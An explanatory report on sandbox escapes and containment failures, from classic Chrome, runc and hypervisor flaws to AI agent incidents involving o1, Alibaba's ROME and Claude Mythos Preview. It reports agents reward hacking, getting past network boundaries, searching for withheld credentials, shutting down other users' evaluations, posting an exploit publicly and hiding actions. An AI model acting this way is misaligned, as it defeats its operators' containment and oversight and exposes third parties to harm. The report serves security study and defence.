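# Sandbox escapes and containment failures in software and AI agents: how often they occur and what they show about risk

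## What a sandbox is and what counts as an escape

A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what the code or AI agent inside it can read, change or contact. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes a controlled environment that keeps potentially malicious software from using any system resource it isn't authorised to use. The entry's oldest definition, from 2000, gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that arrived with a web page and ran on the visitor's computer. The sandbox let visitors run applets written by people they had no reason to trust.

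A sandbox's boundary is the technical limit it enforces, such as a blocked network connection or a folder that the operating system makes inaccessible. An instruction such as "do not use the internet" is not a boundary, because a program or an agent can ignore it. An escape occurs when code or an agent gets past a boundary that the sandbox's builders meant to hold. Containment failure is a broader term for any case in which effects reach outside the intended environment, even if nothing broke.

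An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a task. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Human intruders usually have to work to get their code running on someone else's machine, but an agent's operators give it that ability at the start. For this reason, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) examines only whether an agent can get out, not how an attacker gets in. Another reason for caution, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, is that testers can hardly predict which tools an agent will need, how well it will use them, or whether it will pursue goals that nobody gave it.

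An agent can do damage without having bad aims. It may misread its task or obey hostile instructions hidden in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, always treats the agent as the adversary, because the boundary has to stop the same actions whatever caused them. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, similarly argues that a well-intentioned model can still cause harm if the system around it permits the harmful action, and that an attacker gains nothing by hijacking a model if the system blocks that action. In an informal survey of 68 coding agent users by Prasakis, fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox, though he recruited them largely through his own networks and treats the figure as anecdotal.

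### The common kinds of sandbox

The lightest kind of sandbox is the restricted process. The operating system runs the program alongside everything else on the machine but checks its actions against rules that allow only certain files and network addresses. Seatbelt on Apple computers and Landlock on Linux work this way, and many coding assistants rely on them. The main advantage is speed. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool of this type designed to start in under 10 milliseconds, and argues that heavier sandboxes are excessive for Python code that finishes in 50 milliseconds.

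A container is an isolated set of programs with its own view of files and processes. It does not have its own kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and hardware. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that a container's package should hold only what the application requires, while the host machine's kernel supplies the rest. This keeps containers small and portable, but it also means that all containers on the same machine depend on one kernel. According to *Tracekit Box* (2026), a kernel bug that affects one container therefore affects them all.

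A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. Code that takes control of that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Virtual machines used to be slow to start, but stripped-down versions called microVMs boot in a few hundred milliseconds, and Amazon's cloud business runs customers' code in them.

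A physically separate network provides more isolation than any of these, because it has no connection to anything its operators want to protect. It is secure but very inconvenient. Gold's CNN article *What went wrong* reports a similar suggestion from Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, that companies testing risky models might have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug in instead of working through the cloud.

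The order of strength is a rule of thumb. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but leaves open how a restricted process such as Seatbelt compares with a microVM, since the answer depends on which attacks are considered. A badly configured virtual machine can also be weaker than a carefully configured container. *The Ideal Versus the Real* (2019), a history of both technologies, calls all existing virtual machines and containers "leaky abstractions" that expose more of the underlying system than they need to. Engineers therefore often nest one kind of sandbox inside another. Marchand and colleagues tested agents in a container inside a virtual machine, so that an agent that broke out of the container would still be inside the virtual machine.

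The ranking also covers only protection of the host machine. AISI sorts isolation along three axes: the tools an agent may use, its access to the host, and its access to the network. Strong isolation on one axis doesn't provide isolation on the others. For example, a virtual machine with an open internet connection may fully protect its host while doing nothing to protect the rest of the world.

### The confinement problem

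Computer scientists recognized early that limiting which files a program can read would not fully contain it. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. Engineers already knew how to stop the service from reading files it didn't need. But the service must read the data it works on, and it could send that data to the program's owner. The confinement problem is how to prevent this. A leak is harder to detect than a wrong answer, because a wrong answer leaves the customer with evidence.

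Lampson listed ways in which the data could get out. The service could write it to a file that the service's owner reads later, send a message, or encode a few bits in the bill. It could also vary how heavily it uses the processor and disk, so that another program on the same machine could pick up a signal by timing its own work. This last path is a covert channel, in which two programs communicate through a shared resource that nobody meant for communication. The signal may be slow and noisy, but a suitable code will carry the message reliably as long as the service affects the machine's performance at all. Lampson called a simpler path, such as a note left in a shared file store, a storage channel.

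A confined program that never calls another program cannot leak information, but Lampson called this restriction "quite impractical" because even reading a disk involves a call to the operating system. He instead proposed a rule of transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must be either trustworthy or confined as well. A trustworthy program must block every possible channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list them all in a system of even moderate complexity. For covert channels, he thought it might take fewer resources to limit how much information can pass than to stop it altogether.

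In a hypothetical example of how the rule applies to AI agents, a company gives an agent a container with no internet access and asks it to draw charts from a sales file. The agent needs a charting library that the container lacks. To avoid opening the container to the internet, the company sets up a package proxy, an internal server that fetches software packages for machines with no direct access. When the agent requests the library, the proxy downloads it from a public registry, keeps a copy for later requests and passes it on. The agent gets the library as the company intended, and the container never connects to the internet directly.

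However, the proxy takes requests from inside the sandbox and has a connection to the outside, so it is now part of the agent's outbound access, the network routes from the sandbox to the outside world. If a flaw lets a requester direct the proxy to addresses other than the registry, the agent can use the web through it, even though no one has altered the container. If several agents share the proxy and can write to its store, one can leave a file there for another to pick up. This creates a storage channel between sandboxes that their operators think of as separate. In Lampson's terms, the company has trusted a program that it ought to have confined. Something similar happened in July 2026, when, according to OpenAI, its agents got onto the internet through flaws in a package proxy.

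### How developers test agents, and why they switch off the safeguards

Several of the best-documented failures with AI agents took place during cybersecurity tests. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. Testers give the agent a fictional scenario and usually leave the method open. Each attempt by an agent at a task is called an evaluation run. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went through 141,006 runs in a single review. During a run, an agent may find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about when someone first exploits it. No patch exists for such a flaw, so even a fully updated system is exposed.

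An agent may also reward hack, which means earning its score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, an agent asked to work out how to exploit a flaw might look for the published answer instead. OpenAI describes this behaviour as long-standing and present in all current leading models, and says the line is hard to draw in training because people often want an agent to find shortcuts.

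Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is how often it does so unasked. Risk depends on both. Marchand and colleagues told their agents to break out of the container, so their success rates measure capability, not propensity. Propensity also varies with the setting. In tests after its July incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public product's instructions and surrounding software. These experiments were preliminary and run by the company itself, but a drop that large is reason enough not to assume that rates from a bare test environment apply to everyday use.

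Testers deliberately remove a model's safeguards to measure its abilities. Public models come with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous activity. If a filtered model fails to break into a practice system, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the filter blocked it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the aim is to "measure what the underlying model can do", and developers use the results to decide which safeguards the released model needs. In some of its tests, AISI also allows internet access, since a capable human attacker would have it.

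The reasoning is sound, but it relies heavily on the sandbox. In public use, the sandbox is one of several protections. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the filters are off, the task is to attack something, and the model's abilities may not have been measured yet. Anthropic concedes that the practice is safe only with proper containment. Its models did keep their safety training, which provided some protection besides the sandbox.

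### Four kinds of containment failure

An agent's actions can reach the outside world in at least four ways. "Scope" here means the systems and actions the operators meant the agent to use for its task.

- An agent exploits a flaw in the boundary. OpenAI's agents used a zero-day in a package proxy to reach the internet, and went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
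- Operators leave the boundary open by mistake. Anthropic told Claude models that they had no internet access when in fact they did, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.
- A trusted program outside runs what the agent wrote inside. A coding assistant saves a settings file in its project folder, and an editor outside the sandbox later carries out a command in that file, one of several such routes that Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, found in popular products.
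- An agent uses permitted access beyond the scope. AISI gave its test agents internet access so that they could download tools, and one of them used it to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code.

Strictly speaking, the OpenAI case is an escape and the Anthropic and AISI cases are not. Anthropic's models had no working boundary to get past. AISI's boundary held, and its *Incident Report* (2026) states that this "was not a case of a model escaping". The coding assistants are harder to classify. The agent stays inside its sandbox and writes only where it is allowed to, but its code ends up running outside a boundary that users believed was in place, so it seems fair to count this as an escape of the code.

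Headlines use "escape" more loosely. Fortune put "escaped" in the web address of its story about Anthropic's open connection. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* uses the word while saying that the sandboxes were never broken. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) described the British case as "going rogue", which blurs the same distinction. The loose usage is understandable, because in each case the victim sees an AI system that belonged in a test turn up on a server, and the disclosures came within weeks of one another. In *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, Miner (2026) rightly says that "escaped AI" hides more than it explains, although his fourth category is a controlled study, not the use of permitted access beyond the scope.

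The distinction matters because each failure needs a different fix, often by different people. The software's maker has to patch a zero-day, and the operator needs a second barrier against the next one. An open connection has to be caught by testing the network before the run starts, since no patch would fix it. If an editor runs an agent's files, the editor's maker has to change what the editor trusts, and isolating the agent more strictly would help little. When an agent misuses access it was supposed to have, there may be no flaw to fix. The operator can narrow the access, state the limits and monitor the run live, and the developer can train the model to stay within its task.

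Assigning blame for these incidents is harder than assigning the repairs. Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's conduct matches what its makers intend. That conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, which trained the model, and the company acknowledges that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. The open connection explains how one of its models reached a real system, but not why the model continued its attack after recognising that the system was real.

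## Escapes from browsers, containers and virtual machines

Browsers, containers and virtual machines had a long record of escapes before anyone ran an AI agent inside one. In those cases a person found the flaw and wrote the code to exploit it, so the record shows how well the boundaries hold against skilled human attackers. A publicly reported flaw normally gets a CVE number, a shared identifier that software makers, researchers and governments use to refer to it.

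### Browsers

A browser runs code from every site its user visits. To limit what a hostile page can do, Chrome divides its work among separate processes. Renderer processes handle page content and have little access to the rest of the computer. A more privileged browser process manages them and carries out some of their requests. The boundary consists of the operating system's restrictions on renderers and the browser process's checks on their messages. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over a renderer and another to get out of it.

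In mid-March 2025 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, detected a wave of infections among people who had clicked links in emails disguised as invitations to the Primakov Readings, a Russian policy forum. The emails went to media outlets, universities, government bodies and banks. Opening the link in Chrome was enough to infect the computer. Each recipient got a unique link that soon stopped working, but Kaspersky recovered the code that escaped Chrome's sandbox. It reported the flaw, CVE-2025-2783, to Google, which released a fix on 25 March. Kaspersky attributed the attack to a state-sponsored group whose aim was apparently espionage.

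Kaspersky traced the escape to a logic error in how Chrome interacts with Windows. The browser process failed to check for an obscure special case in messages from a renderer, so it could give a renderer access to the browser process. Microsoft had added the Windows feature behind this special case decades earlier, partly to save processing time. Kaspersky's later analysis, *Mem3nt0 mori*, calls the exploit puzzling because it did nothing obviously malicious or prohibited. Firefox's developers soon found and patched a similar mistake in their own browser. Kaspersky's analysts also found that the exploit shared code with commercial spyware from Memento Labs, an Italian company, and concluded that the attackers had used the same toolset.

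Kaspersky never obtained the exploit that took over the renderer, because it would have had to wait for a new wave of attacks and leave users at risk. Fixing the sandbox escape was enough to block the whole attack.

Other escapes that year also relied on software outside the browser. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, describes five browser escapes. Two depended on features of Windows or Android, and three on the graphics software of particular devices. Google classified none of them as a general break of the browser's sandbox. One attack combined three flaws, in the renderer, a phone's graphics software and the Linux kernel. A browser's sandbox thus depends on code from several other companies. However, this classification somewhat understates Chrome's role, since the check missing in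 the March case belonged in Chrome's own code.

### Containers

A container's boundary is a set of kernel rules about which files, processes and devices the programs inside can see. On Linux, a small program called runc usually sets up those rules. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that Docker, Podman and Kubernetes, the standard tools for running containers, all use runc by default. One flaw in runc can therefore affect a large share of the world's containers. Its worst flaws have come from working with the host's privileges while handling files that the container's author may control.

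In February 2019 the runc maintainer Aleksa Sarai announced a flaw in every version of the program that let a malicious container tamper with the host's copy of runc and gain full control of the machine (Sarai, 2019, *CVE-2019-5736*). The attack required someone outside to start a container from the attacker's image (the package of files used to create a container) or run any command in a container the attacker had already altered. The default security profiles on some systems did not stop the attack, but correctly configured user namespaces did. This kernel feature gives a container its own list of users, so an administrator inside it has no special rights on the host. Sarai found a related flaw in LXC, another container system, and thought most such programs were probably vulnerable.

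Rory McNamara, a researcher at the security company Snyk, found four more escape flaws in November 2023, which the company named Leaky Vessels and published in January 2024. The flaw in runc came from performing setup steps in an unsafe order. *Leaky Vessels* (Smith, 2024) reports that Snyk checked the build files of popular public images and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws, though the check was not exhaustive.

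Three more flaws in runc became public in November 2025, two of which affected all known versions. Each let an attacker make runc use a different file from the intended one. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, called them "very easy-to-make logic flaws" and warned the developers of rival programs, at least two of which had similar mistakes. The maintainers had foreseen one of these attacks. They knew that their fix for an older flaw was limited and had discussed the remaining weakness at conferences, but the new report arrived before they could finish a better fix.

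The same flaw also let an attacker bypass the extra security profiles that many operators apply to containers. A profile that would have stopped one of the other two attacks alone therefore did not stop that attack when it was combined with this flaw. CNCF warned that in a Kubernetes cluster, where many machines run containers together, an intruder could go on to control the other containers on the machine and perhaps the whole cluster. All three attacks required a container with unusual settings, so operators who ran only images they trusted faced much less risk.

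AI tools have given attackers new components to search for flaws. In November 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's makers, published research by Nitesh Surana on container escapes through Docker Model Runner, a tool for running AI models.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, but the host simulates its disk, screen and network card. Software on the host handles commands to these devices, and a mistake in that software can let a command affect the host beyond the simulated device. The boundary therefore consists of the hypervisor and all its simulated hardware.

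The best-known example is VENOM, which the security company CrowdStrike disclosed in 2015. It was a flaw in the simulated floppy-disk controller of QEMU, an open-source program whose code several hypervisors had adopted. The controller stored incoming commands in a fixed amount of memory and, in some cases, let them overflow it. An attacker with administrator rights inside a virtual machine could use the overflow to run code on the host. SecurityWeek's *Decade-Old VENOM Bug Exposes Virtualized Environments to Attacks* traces the flaw to 2004, when developers added the controller. Hardly anyone still used floppy disks, but new virtual machines included the drive by default, and on some systems a separate bug kept the faulty code active after an operator had disabled the drive. CrowdStrike knew of no attacks that had used VENOM.

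Attackers did use the three VMware flaws described in *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025), an advisory from VMware's owner, Broadcom. The first let an administrator inside a virtual machine run code in the host process that operates that machine. That process had its own sandbox, but the second flaw let attackers escape it into the hypervisor's kernel. The third leaked data from the process's memory. Broadcom offered no workaround, so customers had to install the update to protect themselves.

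Attackers may have had an exploit for the three flaws more than a year before Broadcom's advisory. Huntress, a security company, found an exploit kit for them while investigating an intrusion in December 2025. SecurityWeek's *Exploit for VMware Zero-Day Flaws Likely Built a Year Before Public Disclosure* reports that dates inside the files pointed to February 2024. Such dates are weak evidence, because a programmer can alter them. The kit worked on 155 builds of VMware's ESXi hypervisor. Its users had entered the victim's network through a compromised remote-access device and taken over an administrator's account before they tried the escape. Arete, another security firm, reported that ransomware groups also exploited the second flaw after the patch came out.

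### How many escapes come to light each year

Three public counts are useful here, although none gives a yearly total for sandbox escapes alone. Google counts flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was available. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogues flaws known to have been used in attacks, whether before or after a patch, and heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* gives the catalogue's yearly additions. The third count comes from Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers to break into fully updated products. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) and *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) give the totals for its Berlin event.

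| What the count covers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days exploited in attacks (Charrier and colleagues) | 100 | 78 | 90 | year incomplete |
| Additions to CISA's catalogue (heise online) | 187 | 185 | 245 | year incomplete |
| Zero-days shown at Pwn2Own Berlin (Childs) | – | – | 28 | 47 |

Browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the 90 exploited zero-days Google counted in 2025, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. HP's *Reviewing Zero-day Vulnerabilities Exploited in Malware Campaigns in 2025* lists eight in Chrome, which is consistent with Google's figure. Charrier and colleagues think the decline shows both that browser makers' defences are working and that attackers have become better at hiding. The count can't show how much each explanation contributes, because Google can include only attacks that someone detected and disclosed. Google also revises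 its figures as older attacks come to light. The total also depends on how many flaws each attack needs. Several attacks on phones in 2025 used three or more, which raised the total without adding victims.

CISA's catalogue is broader. By the end of 2025 it held 1,484 entries, and ransomware groups had used 24 of that year's additions, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries*. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* explains that an entry needs a CVE number and evidence of exploitation, so the catalogue leaves out secret attacks and flaws without a number. Each flaw has a single entry, however many organisations attackers used it against. The catalogue is also hard to search for escapes. In July 2025 CISA (2025) added one of the five browser escapes that Google later described, but labelled it as improper input validation in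 Chrome's graphics code, which does not identify it as a way out of the sandbox.

Google's five browser escapes and the two VMware flaws that crossed a barrier make at least seven exploited escape flaws in browsers and virtual machines in 2025. The real figure is probably higher.

The Pwn2Own contest gives a better idea of what skilled people can find when paid to look. STAR Labs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* reports that contestants broke Docker Desktop and, for the first time in the contest, VMware ESXi. The same team exploited ESXi again in May 2026 using a memory error, according to STAR Labs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* reports that the attack won $200,000 and also met the contest's extra challenge of running code across tenants, the separate customers who share a server. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day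 One Results* lists an escape from Microsoft's Edge browser that combined four logic errors and won $175,000. An exploit of NVIDIA's Container Toolkit needed only one bug and won $50,000.

Pwn2Own covers only products on its list, and researchers may keep their best discoveries or sell them elsewhere. The rise from 28 to 47 could reflect more targets or more contestants as easily as weaker software. A win at the contest also doesn't mean that criminals knew about the same flaw.

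### How the industry responded

Software makers have never managed to remove every flaw, so they use coordinated disclosure to deal with flaws quickly. A researcher tells the maker in private, the two agree on a date for publication, and the maker prepares a patch before the public learns of the flaw. McNamara found the Leaky Vessels flaws in the week of 20 November 2023 and reported them to Docker on 11 December. Docker passed one on to runc's maintainers, who sent patches to their security mailing list on 17 January. They all disclosed the flaws publicly on 31 January. Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses released their updates the same day, so attackers had little time to study the flaw before the largest providers had a fix.

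Secrecy during this period is also risky, because customers do not know that they are exposed and another researcher or an attacker may find the same flaw. Publishing too much too early creates risks as well. In 2019 Sarai gave other developers working exploit code so that they could test their patches, and scheduled its public release for a week after the announcement. From then on, attackers could use the code against anyone who had not updated.

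Operators are slow to install patches. Degges, Wang and Wheeler (2024) urged them to patch Leaky Vessels quickly, but *‘Leaky Vessels’ Docker Vulnerabilities Found in Many Cloud Environments* (Nisimi, 2024), published within three months of the fix, reported that 60% of cloud environments had the runc flaw. In January 2026, ten months after the VMware patch, SecurityWeek cited a scan in which more than 30,000 ESXi servers reachable from the internet still appeared vulnerable. Some VMware customers had versions so old that no fix existed. Meanwhile, Charrier and colleagues report that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its widespread exploitation is shrinking.

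Bounties give researchers a reason to report flaws instead of selling them to attackers. The Berlin contests paid out $1,078,750 in 2025 and $1,298,250 in 2026, and the organisers reported the flaws to the products' makers. But the contests compete with well-funded buyers. In 2025 Google for the first time attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups.

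The other main defence is to stack layers, so that an attacker has to defeat several. This worked in the March 2025 Chrome attack, where fixing one flaw made the other useless for infecting computers. It worked less well for runc, because one flaw disabled a layer that protected against another. An extra layer therefore helps less when the same mistake can defeat both it and the layer it backs up.

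Most security engineers now assume that any single boundary will sometimes fail. Charrier and colleagues advise defenders to prepare for "when, not if" an intruder gets in, by dividing networks into separate parts, giving each program only the access it needs and watching for unusual activity. LXC's developers regard any container without user namespaces as fundamentally insecure and do not treat escapes from one as security flaws. After VENOM, Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who had worked on the fix, suggested that cloud customers pay for hardware they do not share with other customers, so that an escape would expose only their own virtual machines.

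### What the record can predict about AI agents

Past escapes are a good guide to where an agent might get out. Chrome's browser process, runc and the simulated floppy drive in VENOM all took input from inside a sandbox and acted on it with greater privileges outside. Lampson warned about such trusted programs in 1973, and the package proxy that OpenAI's agents exploited was another example. A sensible way to start inspecting an agent's sandbox would be to list the programs outside it that answer the agent's requests. A lack of known escapes is weak evidence that a sandbox is secure, since the faulty code behind VENOM had been in use for 11 years before CrowdStrike disclosed the flaw.

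The yearly counts are far less useful for estimating how often agents will escape, because nobody knows how many times attackers tried to leave a sandbox and failed, and the vast majority of programs in sandboxes never try. Researchers therefore cannot use seven known flaws in a year to calculate the probability of an escape in one evaluation run. They have to measure it on agents directly.

Past escape rates also depended on how much effort people put into finding flaws. Few people have the skill to find a way out of a virtual machine, and Tod Beardsley of the security company Rapid7 called such escapes "rare and powerful" in 2015. People with that skill had little reason to spend months on an obscure test server that held nothing valuable. An AI agent inside that server can search for flaws during every run, and the only expense is computing time. In March 2026 Charrier and colleagues forecast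 that AI would speed up the discovery and exploitation of flaws, and that defenders would use agents to find and patch them first. Counts from 2025 and earlier don't show which effect will be larger.

The VMware intruders had to break into a company's network and take over an administrator's account before they could attempt an escape. An agent needs no break-in, and its operators may make it an administrator of its virtual machine, which is all the access that VENOM required. Kaminsky saw a similar change when companies moved to the cloud, where an attacker could simply rent space on the same hardware as the victim. Some flaws are less dangerous when the attacker is an agent. The runc attacks of 2025 required control over how a container starts, which an agent confined to a running container normally lacks unless its task includes building new ones. Severity scores depend on the setting,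 so they do not settle how dangerous a flaw is when an agent could exploit it. Sarai scored the runc flaws for runc alone and expected much higher scores for a networked system such as Kubernetes.

These counts cover only flaws in products. They leave out operators' mistakes, such as the open connection in Anthropic's tests, because such mistakes don't get CVE numbers or entries in CISA's catalogue.

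## The first reported cases with AI models, 2024 to spring 2026

### OpenAI's o1 and the broken exercise

The first widely reported case of an AI model leaving its sandbox involved an operator's mistake rather than a product flaw. OpenAI disclosed it in September 2024 in the system card (the safety report published with a new model) for o1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. In one of the capture-the-flag exercises OpenAI ran before the release, o1 had to break into a program running in a separate container. A bug kept that container from starting, so o1 could not solve the exercise in the intended way.

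According to ZME Science, the model then scanned the network, apparently to find out why it could not connect, and found a service for managing containers. OpenAI had misconfigured this service, so it accepted the model's requests and let o1 inspect every container on the host machine. After trying and failing to diagnose the broken container, o1 started a new copy of the exercise, altered to reveal the flag, and read the flag from the log. This was reward hacking, since o1 produced the right flag without showing that it could break into anything.

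Max Schwarzer, an OpenAI researcher, called the episode his favourite in the system card and wrote that the model "broke out of its host VM", according to *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model 'cheated' on an impossible test* in Tom's Guide. That seems to overstate what happened, because none of the steps ZME Science lists involved defeating a hypervisor. In those steps, o1 went from its own container to the service that controlled the other containers. The case fits best with those in which operators left a boundary open by mistake, although the result was much the same as a container escape.

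The episode caused no harm. OpenAI stated that its test infrastructure had stayed secure because it did not rely on the container or the virtual machine for security. The Decoder reports that the company considered the behaviour harmless and within the range of troubleshooting it expected from such a model, but added safeguards. OpenAI also acknowledged that the episode showed elements of power-seeking and instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different final goals will pursue similar intermediate aims, such as more access or resources.

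ZME Science thought OpenAI was playing the incident down. But a single episode can't support the site's prediction that models like o1 will probably try to leave their environment whenever they calculate that this would help with a task, and ZME Science itself was unsure whether the case was isolated. The published accounts also mention no rule against touching the host, and a human engineer would normally be thanked for restarting a broken test server. Still, OpenAI's reassurance was about its infrastructure, not its model. The incident was harmless because other barriers remained in place, and nothing suggests that o1 checked for them before it acted.

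### The ROME incident

The next case came from a model's training, and the evidence for it is much weaker. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how the team built ROME, an AI model for programming and other multi-step work. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train ROME's agents on tasks inside sandboxes. Most of the paper is about training methods, and the incident appears in a short section on safety data.

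Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing Alibaba's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computation to earn digital money. The team first suspected an outside intruder or a badly configured network, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers then compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that produced the traffic.

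In one episode, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address. Because such a connection starts from inside, a firewall that filters only incoming traffic does not stop it, and the outside computer can then send instructions back in. The team also found an agent using the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. According to the paper, neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks. The reported harm was lost computing power, higher costs, and legal and reputational exposure. The team did not report the cost, the number of episodes or the amount mined, and did not identify the outside address.

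The limit on outbound access failed, but the team did not explain how in the paper. If the sandbox allowed outgoing connections in general, the agent may not have had to bypass any restriction. The team wrote that the agent violated the "assumed execution boundary", which would be consistent with a sandbox that was more open than its builders believed. The incident was a containment failure either way, but there isn't enough detail to call it an escape.

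*Let It Flow* drew little public attention until March 2026, when Axios reported on it in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. Neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' questions. A LessWrong forum post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, claimed that the model had worked out that money would help it complete its task, but the paper reports no such reasoning by the model. It calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, without defining the phrase or showing what the model wrote before it acted.

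Commenters on the post objected that nobody had confirmed the story and that the motive was a guess. One asked whether the model involved was ROME, which the paper does not make clear. It says the agent misbehaved during reinforcement learning, which would point to ROME. But the account appears in a section about preparing training data, and the team produced some of ROME's training data by having other companies' models, including Claude, work through tasks.

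Another commenter quoted a follow-up post on X and attributed it to Alibaba. According to this message, a model auditing a server with unusually high processor use had departed from its instructions and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. If the message is genuine, the mining was a misguided way of doing the assigned task, and the theory that the model wanted money is wrong. But the message as quoted doesn't explain the outside connection, and a simulation is hard to reconcile with the team's complaint about diverted hardware and higher costs.

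Sceptics also suggested that an employee had mined the currency, or that an outsider had hijacked the agent through prompt injection. The traffic matched the agent's own actions, which makes a rogue employee less likely but does little to rule out prompt injection, because an agent following instructions hidden in a file would leave similar logs. Others distrusted the passage because a detection program had labelled it AI-written, but that is poor evidence about the incident, since researchers can use AI to describe real events. An agent's actions probably caused the traffic, but nobody outside the team can tell why.

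In response, the team built ordinary tasks with security traps in them, such as a code-editing job that nudges the agent towards changing protected system files, and trained ROME further on examples of agents completing such tasks safely. Axios reports that the researchers also tightened the restrictions on the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave a fuller account of its own case, in which an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview left its sandbox because a simulated user told it to. Mythos Preview had unusually strong hacking skills, and Anthropic released it in April 2026 only to selected partners, mainly so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's system card describes the test of the earlier version, which the company was already using internally. The simulated user gave the model a secured computer and told it to try to escape and find a way to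 message the researcher in charge.

The computer was supposed to reach only a few approved online services. The model developed what Anthropic calls a "moderately sophisticated" multi-step exploit and gained broad access to the internet. It then emailed the researcher, who was not expecting to hear from it. Without being asked, the model also posted details of its exploit on several websites that were hard to find but technically public. Anthropic interpreted this as an effort to show off the success.

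Sending a message was part of the model's assignment, although the sandbox should have made it impossible to email the researcher. The model departed from its instructions when it posted publicly, and the only harm that Anthropic reported from the test was the information those posts leaked. Later retellings sometimes blurred this distinction. Gold, for example, wrote in July 2026 that the model emailed a researcher although it was not supposed to have that capability. Anthropic also noted that the model had not shown that it could reach the company's internal systems or its own weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. The model would need its weights to run independently of the company.

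The test mainly demonstrated capability, because the model was following an instruction. Evidence about propensity came from another part of the system card. Anthropic had used an older Claude model to review several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's training. In some, Mythos Preview had got around network restrictions to download data from the internet that gave it a shortcut to the answer. The technique matched the one in the escape test. Mythos Preview tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In a sample of 300,000 transcripts, those rates would mean about 150 attempts and 30 successes.

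These figures received far less attention than the sandwich incident, but they are more informative about risk because they show the model repeatedly getting past a network boundary when the task did not call for it. They are averages over all of training, including many episodes in which internet access would not have helped, so they don't give the rate for tasks where a shortcut was available. Anthropic said the behaviour was rare even in settings where it could have worked. The review may have missed cases, because an AI model had first summarised the transcripts.

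The model behaved similarly when Anthropic's staff used it in their work. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions. In several, the model searched its computer for passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and sometimes it found them. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it shut down all users' similar evaluations despite warnings to be careful. In rare cases, earlier versions also tried to hide what they had done.

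Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour testing period before allowing wide internal use of the model, but it did not catch the most worrying behaviour. The company explained that long working sessions on networked computers are hard to imitate in automated tests, and that rare behaviour shows up only in a large number of transcripts. It admitted that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first used them. It then changed the training and believed the final version was much improved, but still advised partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do lasting damage.

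### The state of the evidence in spring 2026

By April 2026 there was good evidence that a model could cross a boundary while working on an ordinary task, without being told to escape. Most of it came from Mythos Preview's training, since the o1 case was a single episode and the ROME case was unconfirmed. In Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's responses and often failed. They were most common when the model lacked access it needed for the task, or when a bug or an outage blocked it. o1 had also been blocked, by an exercise that would not start. This suggests checking, as a simple precaution, that a task can be completed inside the sandbox before an agent begins.

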